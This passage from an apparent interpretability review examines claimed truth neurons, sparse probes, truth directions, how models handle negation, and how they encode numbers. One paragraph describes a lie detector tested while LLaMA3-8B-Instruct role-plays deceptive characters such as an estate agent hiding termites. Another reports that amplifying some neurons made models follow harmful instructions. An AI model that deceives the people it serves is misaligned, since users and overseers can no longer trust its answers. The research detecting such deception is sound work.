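The drop on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection procedure made a drop likely. If all other activations stay fixed, a unit's exact integrated gradient equals the change in probability when the unit moves from its baseline to its actual value. Li and colleagues therefore chose units whose removal should make the true answer less likely on these questions, then removed them and measured accuracy on the same benchmark. They chose the units and ran the t-test on separate parts of the data, but they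 do not mention holding back questions to measure accuracy.

They also tuned the percentage in the first filter by hand, starting at 20% for each model and adjusting it until zeroing the units made a "noticeable performance difference" without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values ranged from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because they adjusted the filter until an effect appeared, finding one in all six models is not very surprising. The random units are also a weak control, because most units have little influence on any answer. A fairer control would use units whose effects on the output are equally large but don't favor the true answer.

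### Transfer to other benchmarks

Tests on other questions avoid most of this circularity. Li and colleagues zeroed the same units and tested the models on TriviaQA and MMLU. GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible false answer to each TriviaQA question, while MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Model | TriviaQA baseline (%) | TriviaQA, units zeroed (%) | MMLU baseline (%) | MMLU, units zeroed (%) |
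|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.51 | 62.90 | 62.10 | 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.60 | 55.16 | 51.87 | 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.07 | 59.46 | 50.81 | 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.15 | 62.41 | 61.29 | 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.39 | 52.09 | 45.21 | 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 59.09 | 49.88 | 58.68 | 55.73 |

Accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU. That model also lost only 0.61 points on TriviaQA, so its 35 units had very little effect outside TruthfulQA. OLMo-2-7B fell almost to chance on MMLU but barely changed on TriviaQA. Losing the ability to tell true from false should lower both scores, so its units probably matter for something else, such as choosing among four lettered options.

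Llama-3.1-8B is the best case for truth neurons, with losses of 7 to 8 points on both benchmarks from just 37 units. However, Li and colleagues report no random-unit control for either benchmark. All three tests also require a letter as the answer, so units that help a model match an answer to its letter would pass them too.

### What else could lower accuracy

Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly still includes those it got right by chance. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) warns that these lucky answers mislead neuron attribution. Its remedy is to make three versions of each question with the options reshuffled, and to look for neurons that contribute consistently across them. For a rough estimate of how common lucky answers are, suppose that a model answers some questions reliably and has a 50% chance of being right on the rest.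 Llama-3.1-8B would then answer 24% of the questions reliably and another 38% correctly by chance, so well over half of its retained questions would be lucky guesses. For OLMo-2-7B the share would be about 97%.

Guessing could also reintroduce units that favour one letter. If a model chooses A whenever it is unsure, A will be the true answer in most of the questions it gets right, and a unit that only promotes A will look like a truth neuron. Zeroing that unit would barely affect accuracy once the order is random again. This would fit the result for OLMo-2-7B, although Li and colleagues don't report how often each model chose each letter.

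The wording of the answers is another possible cue. An earlier multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had several false options per question, some of them paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). The two-answer version removes that shortcut, but true and false answers are still worded differently. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

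If those shares hold for the pairs in Truth Neurons, choosing the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing at random when both or neither do, would score 59.5% without reading the questions. Three of the six models had baselines below that. A neuron that favours answers beginning with "No" could therefore pass the selection, and zeroing it could lower accuracy on TruthfulQA. Zeroing it would be less likely to affect accuracy on TriviaQA, where the answers are mostly names, so this explanation fits Qwen2.5-3B better than Llama-3.1-8B.

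A high attribution score also shows only that a neuron influences the output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) makes this point about "knowledge neurons", which earlier researchers found with integrated gradients and believed stored individual facts. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the paper identifies 27 that steer the model towards function words such as "the". On average, the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for a fact included 7.3 from this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of them were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct word by 8 percentage points.

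Zeroing the units in *Truth Neurons* had the expected effect, so they are not just another example of this case. But requiring a unit to stand out on 40% of questions favours general-purpose neurons of this kind.

Li and colleagues also did not match any unit in one model to a unit in another. They base their claim that models share this kind of encoding on the same search succeeding in each model. They found that zeroing the units reduced the probability of the true answer by similar amounts in models from the same family, and suggest that similar training data may be the reason. But accuracy did not fall by similar amounts within families. The two Llama models lost 5.65 and 18.84 points, and the two OLMo models lost 1.38 and 12.54.

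### Probes that use only a few neurons

Another way to look for truth neurons is to train a probe that can use only a few neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers in which at most k neurons have a non-zero weight. With k = 1, the probe is a single neuron and a threshold. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs. For small k, the researchers used an optimisation method that can prove no other subset fits better. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated the process.

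They searched for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations, but not whether a statement was true. Two measures help show what a neuron found this way responds to. *Precision* is the share of the probe's positive labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases it finds. For example, a neuron that responds only to French nouns would have high precision but low recall as a detector of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to something broader, or to several unrelated things.

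The choice of negative examples matters as much as the method for finding neurons. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, the neuron that best separates them may simply detect names of people. If it contrasts politicians with other people, the best neuron may respond to anything political. Similarly, if true and false answers differ in wording, the best neuron may detect the wording rather than the truth.

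In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a related method to find neurons that predict wrong answers. They sampled answers to TriviaQA questions from six models, measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and trained a classifier on these measurements to tell right answers from wrong ones. The training penalised the size of the weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, and fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. In Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was 82.7% accurate, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the same number of random neurons.

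Gao and colleagues think the neurons that predict wrong answers reflect a general tendency to comply, which includes answering questions when the model lacks the information to do so, rather than falsehood itself. When they amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers that users disputed, and follow harmful instructions. So neurons can predict whether an answer is false without representing its truth value.

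Sparse probes also leave it unclear which neurons matter. If two neurons are nearly always active together, the classifier needs only one of them, and which one it selects depends on chance variation in the data. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested for such overlap in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The probes reached AUCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. But 19 of the 22 neurons the probes selected had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron they left out.

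When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and reran the selection, the lists of truth neurons changed considerably. On average, two lists shared between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. The lists for two of the three question sets, biomedical and search-engine, had no neurons in common, yet a probe trained on the search-engine questions reached an AUC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones. Two lists from the same model can therefore differ while carrying the same information, so a mismatch between the lists of two models may not mean much either.

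Whether the information carries over depends on how different the questions are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in five models on six tasks, including legal questions, moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different domains involve different neurons. But the lower AUC on other tasks may partly reflect differences in the tasks' format and in the kinds of error counted as hallucination, which include misjudging the tone of financial news.

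### Sparse circuits of neurons

Finding that a few neurons predict an answer doesn't show that they are enough to produce it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B using grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and they measured the difference m between the two scores. They kept the activations of a chosen set of neurons C, replaced those of all the other neurons with their averages, and calculated how much of the preference survived:

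faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) ÷ (m in the full model − m with nothing intact)

A value of 1 means that C reproduces the full preference. The reverse test replaced C and left everything else intact, which should bring the value close to 0. About 200 neurons nearly passed both tests on sentence pairs that were not used to choose them. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

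Many researchers had expected circuits made of neurons to be much larger, partly because they had measured the feed-forward layer's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also found that integrated gradients, run with 10 steps, was worse at choosing neurons than RelP, which needs only one calculation per prompt because it holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that prompt. *Truth Neurons* used integrated gradients to choose its units, which is another reason for caution about them.

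These results make a small truth circuit more plausible. But grammatical number in short template sentences is a far simpler property than truth. Li and colleagues also tested only the effect of removing their units, not whether those units could separate true from false answers with all other units held at their average values.

Arora and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and changed the activation of one neuron in layer 23. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital (here, Austin) to the state (Texas). The answer becomes wrong only because the neuron helps determine what kind of answer the model gives. Researchers who tested only accuracy on questions about capitals could easily mistake it for a truth neuron.

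### Detecting the word "False"

A word detector is even easier to mistake for a truth neuron. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features inside language models, lists one labelled as responding to the Boolean value "False" in programming documentation. The feature is a direction in the output of Pythia-70M's first feed-forward layer, not a single neuron. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, and the entry shows no example texts to check it against. The tokens the feature promotes most, such as "erals" and "enstein", have no obvious connection with truth.

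Even if the label is right, the feature cannot represent whether a statement is false. In Pythia models, the attention heads and feed-forward layer of a block receive the same input in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's vector, with no information from the rest of the text. A feature computed there has the same value for a given token whether it appears in a line of code, a correct claim or an incorrect one.

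A neuron that represented truth value would have to respond differently to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", even though neither contains the word "false". It would also have to respond to "It is false that Paris is in Italy" as it does to other true statements.

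## How models represent negation

Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth value and changes little else, so negation is a demanding test for a supposed truth direction. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found this with a classifier that was accurate on affirmative statements, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in those statements rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark got probes to work on both kinds of statement by training them on both. This left open whether a model has one truth direction or separate directions for affirmative and negated statements.

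### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argue that there is one general truth direction, but that a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes it with a second direction. They took affirmative statements on six topics, including city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, and negated each by inserting "not". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart, and approximated each activation as

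a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity, so it includes the effect of the subject matter and any constant effect of the word "not". The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but with negated statements the order is the opposite. Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors by least squares.

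The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences when Italy replaces France. It therefore indicates whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not". Despite its name, t_P does not show whether a sentence is negated, because affirmative and negated statements both occur at each end of the direction.

An invented example shows how this misleads a probe. Let t_G be (1, 0), t_P be (0, 2) and μ be zero.

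| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score on (1, 2) | Score on t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The mean difference computed from only the first two rows points along (1, 2), which is t_G + t_P, the affirmative truth direction t_A. This direction separates true from false affirmative statements by a wide margin, but it scores the false negated statement higher than the true one.

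Whether the probe reverses depends only on which of the two vectors is longer. For a negated statement, the activation differs from its average by τ(t_G − t_P), so its score on t_A is

τ (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

In the example, the bracket is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If t_P had length 0.5, the bracket would be 0.75 and the probe would still work on negated statements, but with a smaller margin than on affirmative ones. If t_P had length 1, every negated statement would score 0. The formula holds even if t_G and t_P are not at right angles, because the cross terms cancel. Real activations scatter around these values, so as t_P gets longer relative to t_G, the AUC on negated statements falls gradually from near 1, through 0.5, towards 0.

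Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels and the difference between the averages is 2t_G. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's mixed training worked. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUC of 0.98. On topics that Bürger and colleagues left out when fitting the vectors, t_P had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

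### How much the two directions explain

To check whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. The top two accounted for more than 60% of the variation and nearly matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. They accounted for only about 10% of the variation in individual activations, so most of the variation between statements is unrelated to truth. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of similar importance.

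After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So the model also has information that correlates with truth within a single topic. For this reason, the researchers trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic.

True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats these sentences as neither affirmative nor negated. t_P may instead track how strongly two names are associated, since "Paris" and "France" often occur together, unlike "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven". In that case t_P would resemble the plausibility signal that Marks and Tegmark found, which rises with truth in affirmative statements and falls with it in negated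 ones. Comparing t_P with the direction Marks and Tegmark computed from likely and unlikely non-factual text would test this.

Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. They fitted the vectors separately in each model, so "universal" here refers to shared information, not matching neurons. They did not test whether changing the activations would change the output, so it remains open whether the models use either direction.

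A lie detector built on the truth direction t_G combines a statement's position along t_G with its position along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. This lets the threshold between true and false differ between the two kinds of sentence. On new topics the detector was 93.9% accurate, no better than ordinary logistic regression at 94.6%. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, the detector was 93.8% accurate on 104 clear-cut replies, and logistic regression was 79% accurate. A mean-difference probe reached 90.5% on the same replies, so most of the gain seems to come from how the truth direction is computed rather than from allowing for negation. On 18 lies that one of the researchers had classed as ambiguous, the detector was only 59% accurate.

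### A near-complete reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a clear case of reversal. Its polarity test covers one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appears in affirmative and negated forms, with a true and a false version of each. Vicidomini computed one truth direction, t_A, from the affirmative forms and another, t_N, from the negated forms, then added them to get the general direction. The three scores below are for facts left out of the training data.

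| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| Affirmative | negated statements | 0.079 |
| General | negated statements | 0.954 |

An AUC of 0.079 means that the affirmative direction ranked a false negated statement above a true one about 92% of the time. The AUC is far below chance, so the probe's scores separated true and false negated statements strongly, but with the wrong sign. The comparison with the general direction is slightly uneven because only the general direction was computed using negated statements.

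The two truth directions, t_A and t_N, had a cosine of −0.415. Bürger and colleagues write them as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, so a negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G. If t_A and t_N are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times the length of t_G. Their formula predicts the reversal when t_P is longer than t_G, which makes this surprising result more credible, even though it comes from a single preprint.

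In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, t_G seems to be longer than t_P, because the averages varied most along t_G and second most along t_P. Accordingly, the affirmative probe lost its ability to separate true negated statements from false ones, rather than nearly reversing. The difference may be related to model size, if larger models rely less on association and more on the meaning of the whole sentence. That would fit Bao and colleagues' finding that affirmative probes failed on negated statements in Llama-2-7B but not in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But these models also differ in training data and tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

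Vicidomini also recovered t_P without using labels for which statements were negated. The method takes the difference between the true and false activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences are largest, ignoring their sign. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. When t_G and t_P are roughly at right angles, the method returns whichever is longer, so this result, too, follows from t_P's length in this model. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the method would probably return t_G.

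### Why a sum is not enough

The formula describes where activations end up, not how a model gets them there. To judge "Paris is not in France", a model has to combine two things: whether the city and country match (m = 1 if they do, −1 if not) and whether the sentence is affirmative (p = 1) or negated (p = −1). The truth value is their product, and no weighted sum of m and p can replace it. Suppose that a·m + b·p + c were positive for true statements and negative for false ones:

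| Statement | m | p | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | a + b + c > 0 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c > 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | 1 | −1 | a − b + c < 0 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c < 0 |

Adding the requirements for the true statements gives c > 0, and adding those for the false ones gives c < 0. These can't both hold, so a linear probe can't recover the truth value from a layer that holds only m and p as separate signals. A nonlinear step has to combine them first.

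Two feed-forward neurons would be enough to compute truth from m, which is 1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and p, which is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. One neuron computes m + p and the other computes −m − p, and each outputs zero when its result is negative. The first is then active only for true affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France", and the second only for true negated statements such as "Paris is not in Italy". Their sum is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Neither neuron alone is a truth neuron or a negation neuron, and each would have an AUC of only 0.75 for truth. This mechanism is possible but has not been observed. If a model used it, a search for single neurons that track truth could miss the ones that compute it.

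### Building the opposite concept

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces how models handle "not" when they complete a sentence. Both "Colosseum" and "country" can independently raise the score of "Italy" in "The Colosseum is in the country of". But "not" favours no particular answer in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because it can precede any concept. The paper considers two ways a model might combine "not" with "amphibian". In *suppression*, the model promotes animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians. In *construction*, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes answers such as "mammal".

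One study tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation word. Each pair had one answer that fit the affirmative prompt and one that fit the negated prompt, and a model was correct if it scored the right one higher.

| Model | Correct, affirmative (%) | Correct, negated (%) | Shifts the right way (%) | Correct, negated, with late attention restricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
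| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models completed negated prompts correctly only about half the time, and produced errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". But "not" almost always shifted the scores toward the correct answer. Suppose "bird" beats "dog" by 6 points after "can fly" but by only 1 point after "cannot fly" (invented figures). The second answer is still wrong, but the model has responded to the negation. This is a weak test, because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small.

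Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers partly to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with a concept even when the prompt negates it. To test this, they restricted the attention heads after a certain layer to the first token and the current one. This disrupts a model less than one might expect, because the last token of a prompt already gives those two positions between 64% and 80% of its attention. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models. The table shows the accuracy for whichever layer worked best in each model, which somewhat overstates how well the method works. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the later attention heads cannot be the only cause.

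The shortcuts seem to form early in training. In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. A model that had not yet learned negation would score at chance, so the initial drop suggests that OLMo-2 had already learned to favour the affirmative answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced the correct mechanism mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It starts in the early layers, where attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated concept, such as "gas" in "not gas". By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier at that position could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the prompt was negated. This classifier detects polarity, so its direction has a different role from t_P, which separates true from false.

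In the middle layers, other heads carry the result to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Restricting the heads around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while restricting those around layer 17 raised it. Heads that help with negation are therefore only a few layers away from heads that interfere with it. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers in both models.

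Zhou and colleagues multiplied these heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix to see which words the heads promote. For "not gas" the heads promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Another language model checked the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. In more than 80% of prompts, it found a word related to the negated phrase in at least one layer. It also found a word related to the original concept among the lowest-scoring words in more than 30% of prompts. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

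The exact percentages may not be reliable. A prompt counts if just one of 90 words is related, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so construction is easier to detect than suppression. The causal evidence that the middle-layer heads matter is stronger than the word-count evidence that construction dominates.

The feed-forward layers then strengthen the answer, mostly between layers 17 and 25. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features in these layers. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found such features for 8. The features are directions in a layer's output, so the finding does not show that individual neurons represent the negated concepts.

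### Attention heads in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, claim that a small group of attention heads handles negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They generated 12,000 pairs of matching affirmative and negated sentences and measured how much the negation changed the probability of a target word t:

score = log P(t after the affirmative opening) − log P(t after the negated opening)

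Researchers searched for important attention heads using 938 pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They copied each head's output from the affirmative run into the negated one and recorded how the score changed. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 (L5H11) and head 4 in layer 4 (L4H4).

They then set the top heads to zero during the negated run and tested the model on 402 other pairs. The score rose for all five forms of negation, including "never" and "doesn't", while removing random heads had little effect. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 pairs, removing eight heads instead lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting their activations from the affirmative run raised it to 0.764. The drop of 0.007 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by less than 1%, so it is weak evidence that these heads matter on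 more natural text.

Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure, so they interpret the rise after ablation as a loss of sensitivity to negation. That makes sense only if the target word fits the negated sentence. If the target is the affirmative answer, such as "France" after both "Paris is in" and "Paris is not in", a model that handles negation correctly should give it a lower probability after "not", which produces a positive score. GPT-2 scored positive on every sentence about capital cities, which counts as failure by their measure but as a shift in the right direction if the targets are affirmative answers.

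Al Mofael and colleagues removed the heads only in the negated run, so a higher score means the target became less likely after the negated opening. If the target was the affirmative answer, the heads had been promoting it despite the "not", much like the late shortcuts Zhou and colleagues found. Al Mofael and colleagues themselves suggest that, in their generated sentences, the heads may be biased toward affirmative facts. The experiments show that L5H11 and a few other heads influence how GPT-2 Small completes these sentences, but they don't show whether the heads compute negation or work against it.

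### Units that respond to negative polarity items

Negation also affects which words a sentence allows. Words such as "ever" are negative polarity items, which need a suitable context, often a negation. "The guests had not ever complained" is grammatical, while "The guests had probably ever complained" is not. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) included seven tests of such items among 67 grammatical phenomena in English, and two of the seven involve "not". The tests compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, so the results concern whether "ever" is allowed, not whether a negated statement is true.

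In each of seven models, they selected the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons) whose activation differed most in size between the two kinds of sentence. The selection was stable. When they selected units separately from two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon, at least 63% of the units were the same on average. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points across all 67 phenomena, compared with 1.68 for random units.

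However, different tests of negative polarity items shared few units. On average, two of these tests had 6.78% of their selected units in common, compared with 3.45% for a negative polarity test and a test of something else. Tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book" and "these books", had an overlap of 68.91%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran Russian tests on Gemma-3-4B and found an overlap of 7.13% for negation and 45.86% for agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to. The models have units that respond reliably to particular constructions involving negation, but these results give little evidence of a common set that handles the grammar of negation in general.

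## How the value of a written number is encoded

One direction is enough to represent whether a statement is true or false, but a written number can have any of thousands of values, which a model could arrange in several ways. It could space them evenly along a line, space them logarithmically so that larger numbers sit closer together, or put each digit on its own circle. Researchers have found evidence for all three arrangements, sometimes in the same model. Most of them studied the residual stream, so they found directions and planes rather than neurons.

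### Reading a value along a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition questions, such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?". The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. At the last digit of the first number, a, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the residual stream vector h:

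log₂ a ≈ w · h + b

"Linearly" in the title means that the probe is a linear function of the activations. It predicts the logarithm of the number, which the researchers chose because the numbers cover nine orders of magnitude.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real values in every layer, but this is weak evidence that the activations encode more than a number's length. If the numbers of each length cover their range evenly, a probe that detected only the number of digits would already explain about 99% of the variation in log₂ *a*. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions depended mainly on length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, and in late layers they became noisier. In a control, probes for a random number with the same number of digits as *a* did worse than probes for *a* itself, which suggests that the activations contain more than length.

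The probes were imprecise. In every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the correct value, though this is a strict test because a 1% error is about one two-thousandth of the range the probe has to cover. Nonlinear probes were not clearly better, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the code is linear or close to it.

To find out what Mistral-7B uses, they ran the question again with 9999 in place of 5678. They then copied the layer-8 activations from that run into the original, one digit at a time.

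| Digit copied from 9999 | Model's answer | Sum it matches |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| thousands | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| hundreds | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| tens | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| units | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

At each digit, a probe can read the value of all the digits so far, so the activation at the last 9 of 9999 contains the whole value. Copying that activation changed only the units digit, so the model seems to use each digit separately. Probes could also read the value at later words in the question, but patching the activations at those words had almost no effect on the answer. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that models can encode grammatical attributes without using them.

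The last token before the answer differs because the model has begun to store its result there. Zhu and colleagues trained a probe for the answer at that token and added its direction to layers 14 to 19 of Mistral-7B. This made the model's answer larger in 73% of 1,000 questions. For example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. The direction therefore affects the rough size of the answer, but because any larger number counted as a success, the test doesn't show that the direction carries the exact value.

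### Errors that scatter over the digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals under 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 for a total of 833. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the units digit. If the model stored the total as a position on a line, noise would instead produce mostly close answers, such as 831 or 834.

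They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model encoded numbers as positions on a line, pairs that differed in the hundreds would be the furthest apart, so they should have been the easiest to compare.

### The number 27 on two circles

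A circular code turns a number n into a point on a circle:

n → (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

T is the period, the number of steps in a full turn. With T = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 27 steps make two full turns and end at 252 degrees. With T = 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 steps end at 97.2 degrees.

| Number | Point, T = 10 | Distance from 27 | Point, T = 100 | Distance from 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
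| 27 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0 | (−0.13, 0.99) | 0 |
| 28 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 | (−0.19, 0.98) | 0.06 |
| 37 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0 | (−0.68, 0.73) | 0.62 |
| 77 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0 | (0.13, −0.99) | 2 |
| 127 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 0 | (−0.13, 0.99) | 0 |

The circle with T = 10 encodes only the units digit, but it clearly separates 27 from 28. The circle with T = 100 encodes the last two digits in principle, but 27 and 28 almost coincide on it, so a little noise could confuse them. It also puts 99 next to 0. Together, the circles can identify any number from 0 to 99 despite some noise. If the larger circle narrows the number down to between 24 and 30, and the smaller one shows that it ends in 7, the number must be 27. Distinguishing 27 from 127 requires a third circle with T = 1,000, or a line.

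### Probing and flipping single digits

Levy and Geva looked for a separate circle with T = 10 for each digit place, so 27 would have one point for the 2 and another for the 7. For each place, their probe learns two directions in the residual stream that should give the cosine and sine of an angle, and that angle gives the digit. They ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers from 1 to 2,000, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200.

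From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number an average of 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When Levy and Geva used other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. A single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right number less than 1% of the time, but success was unlikely because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart.

The Llama result is more surprising. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, but Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it must have learned in training that 375 contains a 7. The Llama probes, which were not trained on number words, also correctly decode up to 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

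To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva reversed the sign of both coordinates of one digit. This moves the digit half a turn, which is the same as adding 5 and dropping any carry. If the tens digit is changed this way, "375 + 0 =" should give 325. At layer 3, the intervention produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. A similar intervention along a linear direction produced the exact number in less than 1% of cases.

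These success rates are modest, and Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed signal by 19 to get them. Such a large change probably takes the activations outside their natural range. It also suggests that other copies of the number counteracted the change, and the researchers accept that the model may represent numbers in several ways at once.

### A helix for addition

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined a line with several circles. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models: GPT-J, which got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%). They modelled the residual stream at the first number, a, as

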